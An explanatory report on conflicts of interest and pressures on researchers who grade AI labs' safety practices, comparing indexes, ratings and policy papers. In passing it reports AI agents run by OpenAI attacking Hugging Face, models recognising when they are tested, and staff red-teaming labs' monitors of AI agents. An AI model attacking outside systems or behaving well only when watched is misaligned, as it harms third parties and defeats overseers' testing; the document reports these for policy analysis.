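# Pressures on researchers who publicly compare the safety practices of AI labs

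## What it means to compare AI companies on safety

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers and non-profits have published scorecards, ratings and policy papers that judge several labs' safety practices against the same criteria. Such a document is a comparative assessment, and the person or organisation that produces it is an assessor. In a recent example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

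Assessors cannot inspect a lab or fine it, so they have influence only if readers believe them. Readers have reason to doubt them because many assessors depend on the labs, or on people who own shares in labs, for money, jobs, information or freedom from lawsuits.

### What safety practices are, and why outsiders see little of them

The most familiar practice is testing. Before a lab releases a model, its staff check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as helping with a cyberattack or copying itself and running without human control. Some labs also run uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. Test results depend on how hard the testers try, because a half-hearted test can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

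A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve, all from companies that had promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks have much in common. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the shared parts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including the conditions under which a company would halt development. But the wording is often loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause.

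Labs also let some outsiders examine their work. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or checks its safety claims, usually one lab at a time. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the lab, with almost the same access as an employee. Whistleblower rules set out how employees can report a danger and what protects them if they do. Incident reporting means telling governments or other labs when something has gone seriously wrong.

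Nearly all of this happens out of public view. Anyone can read a framework, but it is much harder to learn whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scores, which rest on the frameworks alone, may be too low for a lab that does more than its framework says and too high for one that does less. Their example is xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. Outsiders could catch that lapse because the promise concerned a public document, but they would have no such gap to notice if a lab skipped an internal review.

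Staff at the Future of Life Institute also cannot verify what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful, which they describe as a significant limitation. They do not grade labs' spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) because labs rarely disclose it.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many details should stay confidential and that many need an expert to interpret them, so more publishing would not solve the problem by itself. It calls for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, as in corporate finance. Meanwhile, labs may be disclosing less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their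 models and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The criteria and the set of companies had both changed, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies did stop publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

By contrast, new laws push companies toward disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which helps the regulator more than outside assessors.

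### Comparing labs and testing a model

A test of one model measures something narrow, such as whether that model can break into a computer network without human help. A comparative assessment covers the organisation, including who can stop a release and what happens to an employee who objects. Two labs might release models with identical test results even though only one of them would have delayed the launch over a bad result.

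Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw a conclusion about the whole company. A model can cause harm even if the lab never releases it, for example if the lab's own staff use it carelessly or someone steals it. Wan and colleagues measure companies because companies make the core decisions about the technology, while most measurement in AI has focused on models.

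The people who do these two kinds of work still face overlapping pressures. An evaluator who wants more access than the public has needs the lab's permission. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs typically grant it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. A comparative assessor can begin with public documents without asking permission, but soon needs the labs too, to answer questions that the documents don't. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to all nine companies, and five returned it.

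Assessors who compare labs also use outside evaluators' work as evidence. If a lab has paid or otherwise influenced its evaluator, any resulting bias carries over into the lab's grade. The institute is evidently worried about this, since it asks labs in its latest survey to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator.

Sometimes one organisation does both jobs. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has also compared the labs' frameworks without scoring them. Donors fund METR, but the same companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units labs use to measure model usage.

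### The assessors and their readers

The field is small enough to list.

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year.
- SaferAI is a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. Stelling and colleagues did their study there, and it rates safety frameworks only.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual project of researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score how much companies disclose, which is related to safety but is a different thing.
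- AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it at its launch, in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as unfunded and unaffiliated. He later wrote, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that he saw it mostly as a collection of information and did not "feel great about the numbers".
- The Midas Project is a watchdog non-profit that monitors technology companies and campaigns against what it regards as corner-cutting.
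- University policy centres publish both papers and scores. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is one of the best known. In Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* was an early attempt at scoring, a rapid review from 2023 in which Amazon got 58%. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a more recent one from the University of California, Berkeley, which covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among others.

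Journalists are the most visible readers. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition. SaferAI's ratings got similar but less attention, including Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Legislators also read this work. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 first edition of their index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

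For investors and job seekers, the case rests more on inference. Stelling and colleagues argue that investors can use an assessment to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that businesses building on a lab's model can see what liabilities they might inherit. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects whom they can hire. That makes sense in AI, where sought-after engineers may be choosing between several labs.

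The assessors believe that the labs read the grades too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed to the number of companies that now answer it. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and xAI, which had taken part before, did not answer this time. Still, if a bad grade can make a lab lose a recruit or an argument in front of a legislature, the lab has a motive to care who writes the grades.

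### Four routes of pressure

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an assessor a reason other than the evidence to prefer one verdict. Pressure on assessors comes mainly through money, seats and jobs, access, and law. The cases that follow are invented.

The first pressure is financial. For example, a non-profit gets half its budget from a donor whose fortune is mostly shares in one lab. The staff are drafting a scorecard that ranks that lab fifth out of six. The donor has never mentioned the scorecard, but the grant is up for renewal in the spring.

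The second route is through jobs and board seats. For example, a young researcher might grade safety frameworks for a think tank after applying to work at two of the labs being graded, and the hiring manager at one of them might have written that lab's framework. A seat on a lab's board creates a similar but more formal tie, because a director has duties to the company.

An assessor's access to information about a lab depends partly on whether people there answer emails. Suppose an assessor has a contact at a lab who replies within a day and explains what the public documents leave out, but last year's rating embarrassed the contact's team. If this year's rating does the same, the contact may stop replying, and the assessor will know less about that lab than before.

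Suppose a watchdog with two employees publishes an article saying that a lab broke its own safety framework. The lab's lawyers demand a retraction and copies of every message the two have exchanged about the company. Even if the article is accurate and the demand fails in court, the watchdog could spend a year's budget fighting it.

Someone makes a demand only in the last of these cases. In the other three, the assessor can work out alone what they might lose by publishing a harsh verdict, and adjust accordingly. This is self-censorship, which means holding back something one believes to be true and relevant because of what might follow from publishing it. An assessor can do this without saying anything false, by leaving a lab out, choosing criteria on which it does well, delaying a report until after the grant decision, or deciding that another topic is more urgent. Each of these choices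 can also have a good reason, which the assessor may sincerely believe. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a choice was self-censorship, since they can't examine a report that was never written.

The choice of criteria alone can substantially change a lab's score and ranking. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which assesses much more than frameworks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, and nothing about it suggests bad faith. But an assessor who wanted to spare a particular lab could often do so by choosing among defensible criteria, and every individual score would still be accurate.

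Pressure can also make an assessor harsher. A donor who fears AI may prefer to fund assessors who give low grades, and a report that finds everything in order is unlikely to make the news. An assessor with known ties to a lab may mark that lab down to prove its own independence. In a comparison, anyone with a stake in one lab also has a reason to grade its competitors harshly.

Axios raised a version of this about the *AI Safety Index*, noting that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. Such convictions could affect a grade, even though they are not conflicts of interest in the sense used above and the panellists may hold them because of the evidence. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers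 to add their own safety controls. Mistral has its own reasons to object, but it could still be right. The institute says that it chose panellists who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, but a check for conflicts would not detect an outlook that most of the panel shares.

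## How a scorecard, a rating and a policy paper are made

Pressure can change a verdict only by influencing a particular decision, such as which companies to include or how much a missing document should count. Assessors divide these decisions up differently. The *AI Safety Index* spreads them over the most people, which makes each one easier to examine separately.

### The AI Safety Index from start to finish

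Staff at the Future of Life Institute began the summer 2026 edition by choosing companies. They looked for those at the top of the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and for former leaders that were still investing heavily. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral.

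Next they settled on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result to check, and sorted them into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its current models and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well the company's framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them.
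- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) ranges from publishing a chatbot's standing instructions to lobbying on AI laws. Answering the institute's own survey is one of the ten.

Thirty-five of the indicators came from the previous edition. The two new ones, on incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain.

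The staff collected public evidence until 3 June, including model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. SaferAI supplied its indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind them, and the staff used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as the starting point for another indicator. Sharing evidence saves work, but a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could appear in both assessments, so agreement between them about a framework is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments.

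On 20 April the staff had emailed each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that rarely become public, such as whistleblower rules and the internal use of unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The institute can't check the answers, so it enters them in the evidence as given. One entry records that Anthropic has put most of its safety framework into operation, based on Anthropic's own survey response. OpenAI, by contrast, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A company can therefore score higher by flattering itself than by answering frankly.

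The evidence went to a panel of seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise, using written standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could treat one indicator as decisive and largely ignore the rest.

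Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, but in the summer edition reviewers explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic. They may have had good reason, since Anthropic had moved into national security early and press reports linked its model to a strike on a school. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh indicators as they see fit and treating every company alike.

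Finally, the staff averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and averaged the six domain scores. They published the averages with a selection of the reviewers' comments but keep individual grades confidential. This protects reviewers from labs that resent a low mark, which matters if they hope to work with those labs later. It also prevents readers from seeing whether seven reviewers agreed on a C or were split between B and D.

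### What it takes to change a letter

The institute converts letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with intermediate values for plus and minus. It then converts the average back to a letter. Judging by the published results, each letter's value is the minimum average needed to earn it. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, even though the closest value on the scale is 2.7, a B-.

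The table compares the scores from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition with those from the summer edition. The last column shows the letter each company would have received in the summer if the institute had rounded to the nearest value.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Published summer grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
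| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F | F |

The finding that three companies failed depends on the institute's practice of rounding scores down to the next grade value. Rounding to the nearest value would raise six of the nine grades and leave Mistral as the only company to fail. Neither convention is wrong, and the institute did not adopt its own to penalize anyone this summer, because it had already given Alibaba Cloud a D- for a score of 0.98 in the winter.

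OpenAI's reported fall from a C+ to a C reflects a drop of 0.03 in its score, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added the two new indicators. Any of these changes could account for OpenAI's 0.03 drop, so the lower grade is poor evidence that its practices got worse overall. The institute also reported the grade inconsistently. Its table shows a C, which is what Axios reported, but the paragraph introducing the detailed results calls the same 2.28 a C+.

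A single reviewer could have reversed the drop. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain, and one of them raises OpenAI by a full letter, or 1.0 on the scale. The domain average rises by a fifth of a point. Since the domain is one of six, the overall score rises by

1/5 × 1/6 = 1/30 ≈ 0.033

which takes OpenAI from 2.28 to 2.313 and gives it back its C+. If all seven reviewers graded the domain, the gain would be 0.024, and 2.304 would still be enough.

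The order of the companies is mostly much harder to change. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Each domain has five reviewers, so to reverse that order, a single reviewer who graded all six domains would have to raise OpenAI by a full letter in every domain and lower Anthropic by the same amount, which would shift the gap by 0.4. Few people could do that without the institute's staff noticing. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the exception, because they are only 0.01 apart.

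The staff who prepare the evidence have more influence than any one reviewer, because whatever they include reaches everyone grading that domain. If an unflattering fact leads each reviewer to take off 0.3 points, about the difference between a B and a B-, the overall score falls by 0.05. A single reviewer who changes their grade in one domain by a whole letter moves the overall score by less than that.

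The choice of domains matters even more. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain equally, an indicator in existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. The institute included existential safety because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that domain, the highest grade any company received. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall grade would be a B- and OpenAI's a C+.

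### Scoring from a checklist

Stelling and colleagues left much less to the individual scorer when they rated safety frameworks for SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and wrote a checklist for each. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it is willing to accept in every area it covers. For biological risks, that might be a number of deaths. The scorer picks one of seven levels between 0% and 100%, giving a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will".

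One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, a second did it for governance, and two more checked everything for consistency. The twelve companies received 780 scores in total. SaferAI published each score with the passage it was based on, the reasoning, and a suggestion for improvement, which came to more than 100,000 words. A lab that objects to its score can point to the sentence that the scorer misread. It could not do that with the *AI Safety Index*, where grades are averages of judgements that the reviewers need not explain.

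Scoring with a checklist still requires judgement. Stelling and colleagues give 25% for a criterion that a company has "partially addressed" and 50% for one it has "moderately addressed", and they concede that reasonable people might disagree about which applies. They also weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. The four groups of criteria count equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% average out to 34%. If the group that covers safeguards counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, 21.6% to 21.0%. SaferAI published its weights, so readers can at least check which rankings depend on them.

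The scorers check whether a framework describes a process but can't tell whether the process is any good, so careful drafting can earn a company credit for a weak process. The company could promise an outside audit, receive credit for it, and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence to find problems.

Wan and colleagues simplified the scoring further for Stanford's transparency index. A company earned one point for each of 100 indicators if it disclosed enough, and none if it didn't. Two members of the team scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then discussed the rest to reach a consensus. Because every indicator counted equally, the team gave a subject more weight by giving it more indicators. Thirty-four concern what goes into building a model, such as training data, computing power and energy, while five concern the risks a company considered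 and how it tested for them. A company could therefore be open about risks and still score badly because it kept its data secret.

Companies participated more in this assessment than in the other two. The Stanford team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent that found material the researchers had missed. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it researched. This arrangement was odd, although the researchers also searched themselves and reviewed everything the agent found.

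All 13 companies then received their draft scores and had a week to give a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and video meetings. By the end, scores had risen by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19, so the average before the replies was about 31 out of 100, compared with 41 in the published version.

Companies corrected mistakes and disclosed new information, and the index is meant to increase disclosure, so a rise of this size is not in itself a sign of pressure. But the size of the gain also depended on a company's effort. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team ended up with considerably higher scores. In such meetings, an assessor hears at length from the company and from nobody who thinks the draft score was too generous.

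### Comparisons by a single author

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) listed things companies could do to improve safety and grouped them into categories. He then scored seven companies on what they had publicly done, without a panel or a second scorer. He weighted both the items and the categories by how important he thought they were for safety.

Someone who works alone and without funding has no grant to lose and no colleague who might ask them to soften their criticism. But no one else's judgment offsets their mistakes or sympathies, and changing their mind about one weight directly changes the result. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman invited readers to tell him what was wrong or missing, which is a form of review, but he decided what to do with their feedback.

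Readers objected, mainly to the percentages. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean and suggested dropping the numbers. In reply to a similar complaint, Stein-Perlman said the numbers were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. One of the site's designers added that they showed readers where companies differed most. This is a reasonable defence of using the numbers as a guide to the underlying evidence, but a weaker defence of quoting a single percentage as a verdict.

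The project also depended on one person's time. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores do not reflect anything the labs have done since.

### How a policy paper compares labs

A policy paper usually starts with a policy question, such as whether voluntary promises restrain AI companies, and compares labs only as far as that helps answer it. The author chooses a few episodes, describes what each lab did, and argues for a conclusion. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET did this in 2023 when they contrasted how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their chatbots. No rule determines how many episodes are enough or how much each should count.

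Some of these documents, like METR's list of common elements, are closer to catalogues. Stelling and colleagues name two other organisations that have compared frameworks without scoring them: the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum. The forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An association can describe its members' policies accurately, but it would have difficulty publishing a list with one of them at the bottom, and leaving out scores avoids that problem.

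When a paper does reach a verdict, the choice of episodes can determine it. The evidence in the *AI Safety Index* includes two episodes involving Anthropic that could support opposite verdicts. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. At about the same time, it replaced binding commitments in its safety framework, including one on pausing development, with recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. Without getting any fact wrong, an author could write about the contract and present Anthropic as a company that accepts large losses for its principles, or write about the framework and argue that it gives up its principles when competitors don't share them.

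The format of a policy paper doesn't require discussing both episodes, though a careful author would, and peer reviewers or editors might insist on it. When the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies in six domains, it has to fill all 54 boxes, and a blank would attract attention. A policy paper on three labs can leave out a fourth without explanation, and most readers won't think to ask why.

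Unlike a scorecard, a policy paper lets the author explain why a decision was hard, take account of circumstances that no indicator covers, and admit that two labs are good at different things. The reasoning is on the page, so a critic can attack it directly, whereas readers of the *AI Safety Index* cannot see how any reviewer weighed the evidence. The *Index* has wide coverage, however, and readers of a policy paper cannot easily tell what the author left out.

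### Where pressure can enter

All five kinds of comparison require roughly the same decisions. The table shows who makes each decision, or what determines it, and therefore whom a lab or donor would have to influence.

| Decision | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Stanford index | AI Lab Watch | Policy paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Staff, using a leaderboard and a regional rule | Whoever kept a promise to publish a framework | Research team | Author | Author |
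| Criteria | Staff | Staff, from other industries' practice | Research team, after talks with companies | Author | Author's question |
| Weights | Each reviewer within a domain; domains equal | Staff; published | One point per indicator | Author | Emphasis in the argument |
| Evidence | Staff, plus company survey | Framework text only | Company reports or team's own search | Author, from public sources | Author's choice of episodes |
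| Reviewers | Seven outsiders, chosen by staff | Four researchers | Two team members per indicator | None besides the author | Editors and peer reviewers, if any |
| Company comments | Survey before grading | No formal round | Replies to draft scores | Open invitation to everyone | Author's choice |
| Wording | Staff | Staff | Research team | Author | Author and publisher |
| Timing | Twice a year | After changes to frameworks | Once a year | Author | Author and publisher |

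Choosing which companies to include can favour some of them. SaferAI rates only companies that published a framework, so Cohere, which published a thin one, is at the bottom of its list with 8%. Mistral promised a framework but never published it, so it doesn't appear. The *AI Safety Index* instead penalises this failure, giving Mistral an F for safety frameworks.

The Stanford team was less consistent about companies that did not submit reports. It gave no score to Microsoft, Nvidia or Apple, which declined to take part, but it scored Anthropic and xAI because it considered them too important to leave out. As with criteria, an assessor who wanted to spare a company could probably find a defensible rule for doing so.

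Companies can also influence the criteria before anyone applies them. Wan and colleagues rewrote most of their indicators for 2025 and kept only nine unchanged. They made some changes partly because of conversations with the companies. On some subjects, a company can now earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, which seems fair. It will also generally get the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it says so clearly. The companies therefore had a say in the criteria, while people who might want stricter ones, such as a model's users, were not obviously included in those conversations. The team also made several indicators harder, so the test did not simply become easier.

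Scorers may have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then rated it third of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and readers can check the published reasoning for every point G42 received. The framework may well have scored highly because its authors knew SaferAI's criteria. One of the Stanford team's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the title page, the scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

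Pressure on wording is harder to detect because it doesn't have to change any score. A writer can say that Anthropic "revised", "weakened" or "abandoned" its commitment to pause, and an editor who swaps one verb for another changes what most readers will remember. In the *AI Safety Index*, the panel supplies the grades, but the institute's staff write the summary and decide which of the reviewers' remarks to quote. They reported that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", which is true but could have been put more gently.

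The timing of an assessment can help or hurt a lab without anyone intending it. SaferAI rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The 34% rating therefore describes a policy that is no longer in force. The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence later, and its reviewers criticised the change. A lab that knows an assessor's cut-off date could publish a good policy just before it and hold back a bad one until just after.

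Assessors can also choose when to publish, but a fixed schedule limits that choice. If the *AI Safety Index* failed to appear one summer, journalists would ask what had happened. A policy paper has no expected date, so nobody outside the think tank would notice a delay.

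## Four views on whether the comparisons can be candid

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the details alarmed people in the field, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. People then began to argue about which outsiders the public should trust.

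Most of the recent debate about candour comes from that argument, so it concerns third-party evaluators more than scorecards. Much of it also applies to scorecards, because evaluators and assessors come from the same small field and often depend on the same donors. But an assessor who works only from published documents has no access to lose. Four main views have emerged, and some people hold more than one.

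### The assessors are too close to the industry

On 28 November, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined whether the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, were independent. Ten weeks earlier, the Forum had published an open letter urging labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman concluded that the members had good reason to appear independent, but that their claim to independence was much weaker.

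Bak-Coleman's argument is about shared funding and staff. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for new evaluator organisations, and people move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk a priority. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at Georgetown's CSET, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Bak-Coleman thinks the problem is that careers like this are typical, and he does not accuse Hedley of going easy on anyone.

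Bak-Coleman takes his test of independence from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict, and then to ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. He applies this test to the whole field by imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluator was "Cleaner Futures". Few people would then think that passing the money through a charity made the evaluator independent.

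He expects his critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former lab employees have sold theirs. He answers that he objects to the structure, not to anyone's conduct, and that oversight needs the public's trust as well as accurate findings.

That answer combines a claim about verdicts with a claim about trust. If ties to labs soften verdicts, someone could in principle detect this in the grades, but the claim about trust could hold even if every grade were correct. Bak-Coleman gives plenty of evidence that the ties exist but doesn't identify a verdict that one of them changed. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because an investor who funds "Cleaner Futures" presumably wants to keep selling oil, whereas many donors to AI safety gave because they thought the technology was dangerous. Donors who also own shares in a lab have reasons to want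 a favorable verdict as well as a harsh one.

On 3 December, Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which mainly criticises the Forum's standard for evaluators but also discusses an individual case. He points out that one of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR before the company's stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also argues that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to please the lab, whoever pays them.

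The pseudonymous blogger SE Gyges (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing evaluators with accountants in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges praises METR for disclosing this, but thinks accounting rules would probably disqualify it from checking Anthropic.

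Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too closely tied to the top labs. Critics have singled out individuals at METR both for those ties and for links to effective altruism. The first complaint suggests that evaluators are too lenient with the labs, and the second that they are too harsh. An official can dismiss an evaluator for either reason, so it matters which one they mean.

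### Closeness is the price of knowledge

AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating what models can do. On this view, the ties that Bak-Coleman traced are to be expected, because few people know how to do the work and most of them learned it at the same few companies. Excluding everyone with a connection would make the evaluators easier to trust, but they could also be fooled more easily.

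Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has made the technical case for evaluators working closely with AI companies. According to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that the danger from a model still in internal use depends partly on how the company monitors it. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI chose it as one in November. Even so, the Hugging Face example is hard to answer for anyone who wants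 to keep evaluators at a distance.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the lab's view. Because some safety information has to stay confidential, the company would rather show it to evaluators and let them report their evidence and conclusions. It wants these evaluators to have expertise and independence, which it takes to mean holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally.

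People who hold this view propose rules to control the risks of closeness. The Forum set out these rules in its letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what their reports say and whether to publish them, and to disclose their conflicts of interest and reduce them where they can. Labs should not own or govern an evaluator or make any payment depend on its findings. Labs could redact a report only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. The signatories also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

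METR similarly reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. The timing of a conflict can also matter. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that the appointment came after the investigation had ended.

METR's publications are the best evidence for this view. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and found more. METR published summaries of both exercises, which counts against the idea that evaluators keep quiet in exchange for access. However, a lab has its own reasons to want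 to hear about a security flaw that it can fix. Publishing a finding that a lab should stop training a model would be a harder test of an evaluator's freedom.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic comes somewhat closer. It described how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and NPR reported that the assessment had led to calls for regulation. One of the evaluators who worked on it had been discussing a job with Anthropic. The tie evidently didn't prevent an uncomfortable finding, but some investors may have read that finding as good news, and nobody can say whether the report would have been harsher without the tie.

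Editorial control also has limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo published for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo therefore has more control over its conclusions than over the evidence readers would need to check them.

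In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) sees a role for outside evaluators but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to audit against. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. If that is right, readers would still depend too much on the evaluator even if the evaluator carefully disclosed their friendships.

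### The critics need scrutiny too

An assessor who gives a lab a failing grade also has donors, opinions and an audience, which may influence the grade. Companies have seldom made this argument at length in public, perhaps because attacking a safety scorecard looks bad. They have mostly made it in short replies to particular criticisms, as Mistral did over the *AI Safety Index*.

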